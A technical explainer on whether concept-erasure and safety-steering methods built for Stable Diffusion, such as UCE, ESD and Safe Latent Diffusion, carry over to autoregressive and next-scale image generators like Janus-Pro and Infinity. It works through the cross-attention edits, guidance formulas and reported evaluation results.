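# Whether concept erasure and safety steering built for Stable Diffusion work on autoregressive image generators

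## How diffusion and token-based generators turn a prompt into an image

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include material the models should not reproduce. Most research in this field uses Stable Diffusion, an open generator. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the model's training data contain adult material and that the model is not fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms.

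Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as nudity, a logo or a painter's style. Safety steering intervenes while the model is generating an image, without changing the weights. Most methods of both kinds come from work on Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a whole image over many steps. Autoregressive generators instead predict an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts text. Whether a method built for one kind of generator works on the other depends on which parts of the model it acts on. This section explains those parts, using the prompt "a Coca-Cola can on a picnic table" as the example for both.

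### Stable Diffusion

A network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each text position. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and keeps the encoder's weights fixed throughout.

Stable Diffusion generates an image as a latent, a compressed array of numbers, rather than as pixels. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, in which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a latent, and its decoder restores the picture from it. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and produces four channels, so a 512×512 colour picture becomes a 64×64×4 latent, with 48 times fewer numbers.

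Generation begins with a latent of pure random noise. The code in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* does this in one line, by drawing Gaussian numbers in the shape of the latent. A U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then expands it again, estimates the noise in the latent. During training it receives real latents with known noise added, and it learns to minimise

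$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\tau(y)$ the text vectors for the prompt $y$. At generation time a sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise and hands the result back to the U-Net for the next round. CompVis used 50 such steps in its own evaluation. The decoder then turns the last latent into pixels. Every part of the picture stays open to revision until the end.

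The words reach the U-Net through cross-attention. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a work on guiding Stable Diffusion through its attention layers, places these layers at four resolutions of the network (64, 32, 16 and 8), each after a self-attention layer in which image positions exchange information among themselves. A cross-attention layer has three matrices, and Rombach and colleagues define it as

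$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y), \quad \text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ holds one vector per image position and $d$ is the length of a query or key. At 16×16 resolution there are 256 positions, each with its own query. The layer scores each query against the key of every text position, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the image position receives the sum of the value vectors multiplied by those weights. So each word has a measurable influence on each image position. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots these weights as one map per word for Imagen, a Google diffusion model with the same type of layer, and follows the maps for "bear" and "bird" through the denoising steps.

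Only text vectors pass through $W_K$ and $W_V$. The queries change as the image forms, but the text vectors and the matrices stay fixed, so the keys and values for "Coca-Cola" are the same at every step. Several erasure methods rely on this to change what a phrase contributes to an image by editing two matrices in each cross-attention layer, without touching the layers that process only the image.

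The other piece of machinery that they borrow is classifier-free guidance. A diffusion model that simply follows its prompt tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one at random during training. At each sampling step they combine the two predictions:

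$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big), \quad s = 1 + w.$$

The second form is more common in software, and the guidance scale of 7.5 in CompVis' example code is a value of $s$. For Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4, CompVis dropped the text from 10% of training examples to improve this kind of sampling. Guidance requires a second prediction at every step, and the Calvin University code runs both predictions in one batch. Stronger guidance also improves quality but reduces variety.

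By Bayes' rule, the probability of the prompt given a noisy latent is proportional to $p(z_t \mid c)/p(z_t)$. If both predictions in the bracketed difference were exact, the difference would give, up to a scale factor, the direction in which that probability changes fastest. Ho and Salimans caution that a trained network's difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier, but as a working approximation it isolates what the prompt adds. Reversing the sign of the difference, with "nudity" or "Coca-Cola logo" as the condition, moves the prediction away from the concept. This technique, called negative guidance, is the idea that transfers most readily to other architectures, because it requires only two predictions and a way to subtract them.

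### Decoder-only generators

A decoder-only generator is a single transformer of the kind behind language models, so an image tokenizer has to put pictures into a form that resembles text. The tokenizer's encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, finds the closest entry in a learned list (the codebook), and records that entry's number as a visual token. A decoder, trained along with the encoder, converts a full grid of visual tokens back into pixels.

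To generate the Coca-Cola can, the transformer takes the prompt as a run of text tokens and continues it with visual tokens, usually row by row from the top left. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, a paper on erasure in these models, write the probability of the whole image as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c).$$

At each position $k$, the transformer uses the text prompt $c$ and the visual tokens already generated, called the visual prefix $x_{<k}$, to give every entry in the codebook a score, or logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token and adds it to the prefix. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Janus-Pro, an open generator of this type. A language model processes the prompt, a smaller component called the image head converts the model's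 output vectors into codebook entries, and the tokenizer's decoder turns those entries into an image.

Guidance carries over with logits in place of noise. The transformer runs twice on the same visual prefix, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler uses

$$z = z_\varnothing + s\,(z_c - z_\varnothing).$$

Because a softmax follows, guidance changes the probability of a token $v$ multiplicatively: $p(v) \propto p_\varnothing(v)\,\big(p_c(v)/p_\varnothing(v)\big)^s$. If a token has a probability of 2% with the prompt and 1% without it, then at $s = 5$ its weight becomes $0.01 \times 2^5 = 0.32$ before renormalisation, while a token that is equally likely in both runs keeps its original weight. A modest preference for a token can therefore decide the outcome, and negative guidance can suppress a token in the same way.

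The larger difference from Stable Diffusion is how these models combine text and image. Fan and colleagues point out that they have no cross-attention. Prompt tokens and visual tokens sit in one sequence and pass through the same query, key and value matrices, so no $W_K$ handles text alone. Imagen is an intermediate case. According to *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, some of its layers append the text vectors to the keys and values of self-attention, and the editing method alters only the text part. An editing method can similarly separate text from image activations in a decoder-only generator at run time, because each activation belongs to a known position in the sequence, but it cannot separate the weights this way because every position shares them.

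The sampling order also matters, because a visual token stays fixed once drawn and every later token depends on it. If the first rows already contain the top of a red can, the later rows depend on those tokens as well as on the prompt. No single token stands for Coca-Cola. Each token encodes a small patch, so the concept exists only in how the tokens are arranged, and Shakibania and colleagues note that many different combinations can yield similar brand markings.

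### Next-scale prediction in Infinity

Infinity, a generator from ByteDance, also predicts visual tokens, but from coarse to fine instead of from corner to corner. As *Infinity* (2024) describes it, the tokenizer represents a picture as a stack of grids $R_1, \dots, R_K$. The first has a single cell. For a 1024×1024 picture there are thirteen grids, and the last measures 64×64. Each grid holds only what the coarser ones have failed to capture, and adding them up, after enlarging each to full size, approximates the features of the picture:

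$$F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{up}(R_i).$$

The transformer predicts one whole grid at a time, given the coarser grids and the text vectors $\Psi(t)$:

$$p(R_1, \dots, R_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(R_k \mid R_1, \dots, R_{k-1}, \Psi(t)).$$

The model generates all the cells of a grid in parallel. The thirteen grids contain 10,521 cells in total, so the model takes thirteen rounds, while a generator that produces one token at a time would take 10,521. The developers report that it generates an image in 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion model of about the same size.

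Infinity's text vectors come from Flan-T5, a Google language model, and enter the transformer by two routes. The first is a cross-attention layer in every transformer block, between the self-attention and feed-forward layers. Infinity is the only token-based generator in this comparison with the cross-attention structure that Stable Diffusion editing methods target. The second is the starting vector, which is also derived from the text and from which the transformer predicts the first, single-cell grid. An edit confined to the cross-attention matrices does not block the text's influence through this starting vector.

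Infinity's tokens are also unusual in that each is a string of binary digits rather than an index into a codebook. Each digit records the sign of one component of a feature vector. With 32 digits, there are over four billion possible tokens. At a layer width of 2,048, a conventional output layer with one score per token would need 8.8 trillion parameters, whereas 32 yes-or-no classifiers need 0.13 million. A tiny change in a feature close to zero flips only one digit, whereas it can turn a codebook index into an entirely unrelated one. A training loss designed to remove a concept from Infinity therefore has to change a set of binary probabilities, rather than a noise vector, as in Stable Diffusion, or one choice from a list.

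Guidance again acts on logits, and the model's image quality depends on it. In the developers' tests, FID (a measure of image quality explained below; lower is better) fell from 4.84 without guidance to 2.82 at a scale of 4. During training, the developers also flip a random share of the digits and recompute the targets for the finer grids, so the transformer learns to compensate at later scales for mistakes at earlier ones.

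### The open models side by side

The models in the table recur in research on concept erasure. *Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which adapts concept erasure to Infinity, classifies Flux, from Black Forest Labs, as a transformer-based diffusion model trained by flow matching. In flow matching, which is related to noise prediction, the network learns the direction from noise towards an image. The rows for Stable Diffusion and Infinity follow the developers' own documents. The other five rows follow second-hand descriptions in papers on erasure, and the LlamaGen row also draws on the Infinity paper.

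| Model | How text enters | What the model predicts | Do the same weights also read images and write text? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP vectors, through cross-attention in a U-Net | Noise in a continuous latent | No | CompVis |
| Flux | Inside a transformer that takes the place of the U-Net | Direction from noise towards an image | No | Zhong and colleagues |
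| Infinity | Flan-T5 vectors, through cross-attention in every block and through the starting vector | Binary digits of all visual tokens at the next scale | No | *Infinity* |
| LlamaGen | As a prefix to the visual tokens | Next visual token | No | *Infinity*; Shakibania and colleagues |
| Janus-Pro | As prompt tokens in a pretrained language model | Next visual token | Yes, with separate visual encoders for the two tasks | Fan and colleagues; Shakibania and colleagues |
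| Liquid | As prompt tokens in a language model whose vocabulary includes visual tokens | Next visual token | Yes | Shakibania and colleagues |
| Emu3-Gen | As prompt tokens in the same sequence | Next visual token | Not in this variant, which specialises in images; the Emu3 family also covers text and video | Shakibania and colleagues |

"Autoregressive" models differ in ways that matter for editing them. Infinity takes in text at a point similar to Stable Diffusion, but its output is like Liquid's. A method's success on Infinity is therefore weak evidence that it will work on Janus-Pro. The fourth column points to a risk that Stable Diffusion does not have. In Janus-Pro and Liquid, the weights used to generate an image of a Coca-Cola can also be used to answer a question about a photograph of one, so a careless edit could damage abilities unrelated to image generation.

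### Erasure, steering and filtering

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, while the rest of its output stays the same. Some methods compute the change in one step; others fine-tune the model on targets from a frozen copy of itself. Erasure is useful when a developer discovers an unwanted concept after training, because rebuilding the dataset and retraining would, according to Zhong and colleagues, impose an impractical computational burden. Fan and colleagues define a concept as a set of features that gives rise to similar images, and observe that countless words and phrases can correspond to it. A method that removes the model's response to one word may therefore leave the concept in place.

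Safety steering changes a model's predictions or internal activations during generation, but not its weights. The simplest case is negative prompting, in which the sampler replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, so guidance towards the user's prompt also steers away from that concept. Steering needs no training, and an operator can adjust it for each request, but it works only while the operator keeps it switched on. For this reason, Shakibania and colleagues consider erasure significantly harder to circumvent. This is hard to dispute for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads one controls the sampling code and can switch steering off.

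Filtering prompts or finished images does not change the generator. A separate classifier either blocks a prompt before the generator runs or inspects the finished image and withholds it, so the generator can still produce the concept even though the user never receives it. Developers also filter training data, but this has to happen before the model is trained. Outputs alone can't fully distinguish filtering from erasure, because a blank result from a filtered generator and a harmless picture from an erased one both count as "no nudity", although they support different conclusions about the weights.

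### Three basic measures

The detection rate is the share of generated images in which a classifier finds the concept. Shakibania and colleagues use NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, for nudity; a classifier called Q16 for gore; and a majority vote among three vision-language models for logos. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. Unmodified Liquid's nudity rate is 17.83% on I2P, a set of prompts from real users, and 91.58% on Ring-A-Bell, a set built to provoke such images. Zhong and colleagues instead report the number of sensitive items NudeNet finds, which is 158 for unmodified Infinity. This count can't be used to judge how often the concept appears without the number of images.

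FID, short for Fréchet Inception distance, measures whether the model still makes normal-looking pictures. An image-recognition network converts a batch of generated images and a batch of reference images into feature vectors, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two batches:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

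Lower scores are better, but they are comparable only when computed against the same reference images. Infinity's developers report 2.82 on their own validation set, while Zhong and colleagues report 31.1 for the same two-billion-parameter model before any erasure. The relevant result in an erasure study is therefore the change from the unmodified model, measured under the same set-up.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score rises with their similarity. Like FID, the score is hard to compare across papers. Zhong and colleagues report 31.7 for unmodified Infinity, while Shakibania and colleagues report between 13.06 and 13.32 for unmodified Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. The gap is probably due more to differences in CLIP version, prompts or scaling than to the generators. A high score on ordinary prompts is a sign that erasure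 has left the rest of the model intact, but a perfect match on a prompt that asks for the erased concept would mean that the erasure had failed.

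## What the Stable Diffusion methods change, and what each needs from the model

Six methods from 2022 and 2023 supply most of the ideas that researchers now try to move to token-based generators. Although the methods are old for this field, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses three of them as baselines. Each method depends on features of Stable Diffusion that the original papers mostly take for granted. Unless another source is named, the results below are those the developers first reported from their own tests.

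### TIME: new keys and values for an old prompt

Stable Diffusion usually draws red roses when a prompt doesn't specify a colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduces TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), a method for changing such defaults. TIME takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses", and alters $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the source prompt produces the keys and values of the destination prompt. The best-known closed-form erasure method builds directly on TIME, although TIME is not itself an erasure method.

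Let $e_i$ be the text vector of a word in the source prompt and $e_i^*$ the vector of the same word in the destination prompt. The two vectors for "roses" differ, because the text encoder mixes the meaning of neighbouring words into each vector, and "roses" after "blue" already carries some of the blue. TIME discards the vector for "blue" itself. It uses the old matrix $W$ to compute the desired output $v_i^* = We_i^*$, then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

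$$\sum_i \lVert W'e_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term moves the old prompt to its new output. The second keeps the matrix close to the original, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* e_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

A closed-form edit computes a weight change of this kind in one step, without training. Orgad and colleagues apply it separately to the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

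TIME was tested on 104 pairs of source and destination prompts, using CLIP to classify which prompt of a pair each image matched better. Before the edit, 10.5% of images for the source prompt matched the destination; afterwards 88.1% did. The change also reached related prompts. For example, after an edit that turned dogs green, "a puppy" should produce a green puppy. Across all such cases, the success rate rose from 12.3% to 69.0%. But the edits also damaged neighbouring concepts. Prompts that should have kept their old meaning, such as "a cat" after the dog edit, did so in 68.3% of images, down from 90.1%. General image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 12.10 against 12.67 before. An erasure study that reports only FID can therefore miss damage to the concepts closest to the edited one.

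### UCE: a list of concepts to change and a list to keep

The $\lambda$ term in TIME resists change in every direction equally, so it gives no special protection to cats when the edit concerns dogs. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with an explicit list. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and minimises

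$$\sum_{e_i \in E} \lVert W'e_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{e_j \in P} \lVert W'e_j - We_j \rVert_2^2.$$

The solution is again a product of two brackets:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* e_i^\top + \sum_{P} We_j e_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} e_i e_i^\top + \sum_{P} e_j e_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The choice of $v_i^*$ determines what the edit does. To erase the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues give her name the output of the word "art". To moderate nudity, they give the word "nudity" the output of an empty prompt. When a name has several tokens, they align its last token with the last token of the new phrase.

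A small case makes the formula concrete. Suppose that text vectors have two components and that the old matrix is the identity, so each word's output equals its vector. "Church" is $(1,0)$ and must now give $(0.6,0.8)$, the output of some harmless replacement. "Tree" is $(0,1)$ and must stay as it is. The first bracket is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

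The second bracket adds up to the identity, which is its own inverse, so the first bracket is the new matrix, with rows $(0.6,0)$ and $(0.8,1)$. "Church" now gives $(0.6,0.8)$ and "tree" still gives $(0,1)$, as required. TIME's formula, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and no entry for "tree", would give about $(0.64,0.73)$ for "church", because the penalty keeps the output slightly closer to its original value.

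Now take a synonym, say "chapel", at $(0.8,0.6)$, which is on neither list. Its old output was $(0.8,0.6)$ and its new one is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.48\\1.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit moved "church" by $(-0.4,+0.8)$ and "chapel" by $(-0.32,+0.64)$, four fifths as far, because "chapel" has a component of 0.8 along "church". This leaves "chapel" farther from the replacement, $(0.6,0.8)$, than it was before the edit, at a distance of 0.46 instead of 0.28. We can't tell from the algebra what picture such an output produces. The same goes for "church" itself in a long prompt, because the encoder gives the word a somewhat different vector there from the one on the list. UCE therefore assumes stable word vectors, meaning that the vectors a user's prompt produces have to lie close to those in the edit.

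The second assumption is that only text passes through the edited matrix, which is true of $W_K$ and $W_V$ in Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues present UCE as a method for any linear projection layer, and the algebra does work for any such layer. But if image positions used the same matrix, an image vector at $(0.8,0.6)$ would shift just as "chapel" did, even in a picture whose prompt had nothing to do with churches.

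Real text vectors have hundreds of components, and a few concepts do not span that space, so the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a successor to UCE on the same matrices, writes the UCE objective with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists. *Continual Concept Erasure* likewise runs UCE with a regularisation strength of 0.5. The version of UCE used in later comparisons therefore keeps some of TIME's penalty.

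Gandikota and colleagues erased ten everyday object classes one at a time, without a preservation list, and generated 500 images per class. A classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's images and in 2.6% after the edit. Recognition of the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly above the original. Garbage trucks (14.8%) and churches (8.4%) were the most persistent. The method could also erase up to 100 artists at once with little damage to the model, as the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. At 500 artists the model broke down, with a CLIP score of 21.06 and an FID of 72.40. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to keep its abilities. The cause may also be algebraic, since one matrix has to satisfy every edit and can only average those that conflict.

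Nudity was harder to erase. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 49% fewer images after UCE was applied. Many of these prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity, so an edit tied to one word's vector has little effect on them.

### ESD: training the model on its own negative guidance

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) train the weights instead of solving for them. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), is a form of erasure fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to answer prompts for a concept as if the concept were absent. The frozen original model, called the teacher, supplies the training targets for a second copy, called the student.

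The starting point is a wish about probabilities. An image $x$ should become less likely the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the teacher, $\theta$ the student and $\eta$ the strength of erasure. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with a ratio of image probabilities, and the gradient of the logarithm turns that ratio into a difference of noise predictions. The student's target for the concept prompt is then

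$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This trains negative guidance into the weights. If the teacher predicts 0.2 at some position with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", then at $\eta = 1$ the student learns to predict $-0.1$ for "Van Gogh". The target lies past the empty-prompt prediction, in the direction away from the concept.

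In each training step, the student partly denoises a random latent under the concept prompt. The teacher then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt and without it. Training combines these two predictions into a target and updates the student's weights to reduce the squared error between its own prediction and that target. The developers ran 1,000 such steps, one latent at a time, and needed only the name of the concept, without any images.

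ESD's developers found that the result depends heavily on which weights they trained. Self-attention layers add car-like features to a picture of a car whether or not the prompt contains "car", whereas what cross-attention layers add depends on the word. ESD therefore has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that users request by name, such as an artist. ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention and suits concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt. When the developers used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed elements of his style from images imitating other painters.

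For styles, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Genuine works scored 3.85 on average and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. ESD-x lowered the imitations' score to 1.12, compared with 2.22 for negative prompting. For nudity, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, and ESD-u produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data, produced 417.

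Erasing a concept also damages others. ESD-u lowered recognition of ten erased object classes from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also lowered recognition of the remaining classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were still recognized in 54.2% of images after being erased, because the training often removed the crosses and left the buildings. Raising the strength $\eta$ erases more of the target but does more damage to other concepts. At $\eta = 1$, nudity fell by 83% and accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, they fell by 88% and 14%. At $\eta = 10$, the reduction in nudity rose only to 92%, while the loss of accuracy rose to 34%.

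These numbers are hard to compare across studies. The UCE paper by Gandikota and colleagues reports a 64% nudity reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts, not 83%. The two papers cite different releases of NudeNet, which may account for part of the gap. Training settings also vary. *Continual Concept Erasure* trains ESD-x for 200 iterations at ten times the original learning rate, so "ESD" in a recent results table can refer to a rather different model.

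Other researchers dispute parts of ESD's design. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) rejects the claim that removing nudity requires training outside cross-attention, and suggests that the negative-guidance target may have caused the weak results that led to ESD-u. *CRCE* (2025) objects that ESD removes one named target without accounting for related concepts. ESD's developers did report that generic prompts can erase synonyms too, so *CRCE*'s objection is more about how far the erasure spreads than whether it spreads.

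ESD requires a prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the difference between them must be meaningful, as it is for noise vectors. Choosing between ESD-x and ESD-u also requires the weights that read the prompt to be separate from those that process the image; without that separation, the two variants are the same.

### Concept ablation: a positive target instead of a negative one

ESD moves the model away from a target concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) instead overwrites the target with an anchor, a broader or similar concept that the user names. For example, "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat" and "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting".

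For Grumpy Cat, the developers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. In each training step they add noise to one of these images and compare two predictions on the same noisy latent:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert \operatorname{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\text{anchor})\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\text{target}) \big\rVert\Big].$$

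Here $w_t$ is a weight for the noise level, and $\operatorname{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed and adjusts only the other prediction. In principle, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen teacher. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the student, assuming that the student's prediction for "cat" barely changes during training. They also add the ordinary diffusion loss on the anchor prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and training might otherwise change what the model generates for that word too.

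The loss derives from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over whole denoising runs. For a diffusion model, this divergence splits into a sum with one term per step. The training procedure can therefore pick a step at random, add the matching amount of noise to a finished picture, and train on that step alone, without running the sampler. In a token-based generator, the counterpart to the noisy latent is the visual prefix, which can be cut from a finished image at any point but, unlike a noisy latent, already fixes part of the picture.

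Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler "noise-based" version, which continues normal training on mismatched pairs, such as the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of some other cat. It converged more slowly and did more harm to neighbouring concepts, so they dropped it for their later experiments. But it requires the least from the model of all the methods described here, since any generator that accepts further training on captioned images could use it.

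The experiments compared training three sets of weights: the key and value matrices, the text embedding, and the entire U-Net. Training only the embedding worked well on exact prompts, but prompts with small spelling mistakes still produced the erased character. Training the key and value matrices was more robust. Training the whole U-Net worked best on memorised images, which the model reproduces almost exactly from its training data. Across eight such cases, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. Erasing one concept takes about five minutes.

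The developers report that after they removed Van Gogh, the model still produced his best-known picture when the prompt asked for a "starry night painting". They could remove that phrase too once they had found it, but the user has to find each phrase that still works. This is another form of the synonym problem from the worked edit, since training affects only the prompts in the training set and those similar to them.

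### Forget-Me-Not: turning attention away from a word

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, leave the predictions aside and train on the weights that image positions give to each word in cross-attention. Forget-Me-Not feeds the U-Net a noisy reference picture of the concept together with a prompt that names it, collects the attention maps $a$ that belong to the concept's text positions $n$, and minimises their squared size:

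$$L = \sum_{a} \lVert a^{[n]} \rVert^2.$$

As these weights shrink, the image positions stop drawing information from "Elon Musk". Since the weights at each position sum to one, the attention moves to the other words in the prompt. The loss does not determine what replaces the concept. For example, in one of the developers' nudity tests, a naked man turned into a group of smiling women.

Training can take as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues trained the full U-Net instead of only the cross-attention layers, the model sometimes collapsed before it lost the concept. For concepts that are hard to put into words, they first use textual inversion to learn an artificial word vector from the reference pictures, then suppress that vector. For "airplane", however, the learned vector failed, although the ordinary word worked.

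The quantitative evidence for this method is thinner than for the others. Zhang and colleagues introduced a memorisation score, which uses textual inversion to find the word vector that best recreates pictures of the concept and measures its similarity to the concept's name. The score fell from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh, from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk and from 0.877 to 0.808 for horses. They don't say how low the score must be for a concept to count as forgotten, and the score is not a detection rate. The nudity test used one prompt and eight training images.

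In their comparison with simpler approaches, Zhang and colleagues state that the method "only applies to models with cross attention". They expect that the underlying idea may extend to other multimodal generators, and work on Flux partly supports this.

### SLD: guidance with a third prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, is a form of safety steering. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe the unwanted content in a prompt $S$ that lists terms such as "hate, harassment, violence" and "nudity". At every denoising step the U-Net makes three predictions instead of two: one with the empty prompt, one with the user's prompt $p$ and one with $S$. The sampler uses

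$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s_g\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(S) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big),$$

where all predictions refer to the same latent, $s_g$ is the ordinary guidance scale, and $\mu$ gives each element of the latent its own strength.

Plain negative prompting pushes the whole latent away from the concept. SLD applies the push only where the prompt appears to lead towards it. For each element, the method computes $\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(S)$. If the difference is at or above a threshold $\lambda$, then $\mu$ is zero and the element keeps its normal guidance. If it is below the threshold, $\mu$ is the size of the difference times a scale $s_S$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_S = 1{,}000$, an element with predictions of 0.5000 for the prompt and 0.5004 for $S$ has a difference of $-0.0004$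 and gets $\mu = 0.4$. An element with 0.30 and 0.20 gets zero. (The published equation has "max" where the accompanying explanation of the cap calls for "min", a trap for anyone who implements it from the formula.)

Two further settings limit unwanted changes to the image. A warm-up period delays the steering for the first steps so that the picture's layout can form. A momentum term strengthens the steering on elements that have needed it for several steps in a row.

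Schramowski and colleagues assembled the I2P prompts to measure the effect. They included harmless-looking prompts because these can also produce explicit images. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "<country> body" for 50 countries, an average of 35% of the images were explicit, rising to over 75% for Japan. A filter for explicit words would let all of these prompts through.

The SLD paper reports that SLD suppresses inappropriate content with no adverse effect on overall image quality. The FID scores, where lower is better, are hard to reconcile with that. The ESD paper quotes the SLD paper's scores of 16.90 for its medium setting and 18.76 for its strongest, compared with 14.50 for the unmodified model. Gandikota and colleagues, who wrote the ESD paper, measured 18.71 and 25.29 for the same settings. When they replaced SLD's safety prompt with an artist's name, participants rated the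 remaining likeness at 2.00, between the ratings for ESD-x and negative prompting.

SLD needs only one of the four assumptions behind these methods, but in a strong form. The three predictions must be continuous quantities that the sampler can add and subtract, and the difference at each element must be meaningful, because SLD applies its threshold to each element separately.

### Flux: denoising without a U-Net

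Stable Diffusion combines step-by-step denoising with fixed text vectors and a cross-attention layer that reads them. Diffusion transformers such as Flux keep the denoising but not the other two, so they lie between Stable Diffusion and the token-based generators. They use flow matching and replace the U-Net with a transformer, and *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) lists two other differences from Stable Diffusion: Google's T5 as the text encoder, and rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating queries and keys. Text and image positions attend to one another inside the transformer, so the vector for a word changes from layer to layer and with the image.

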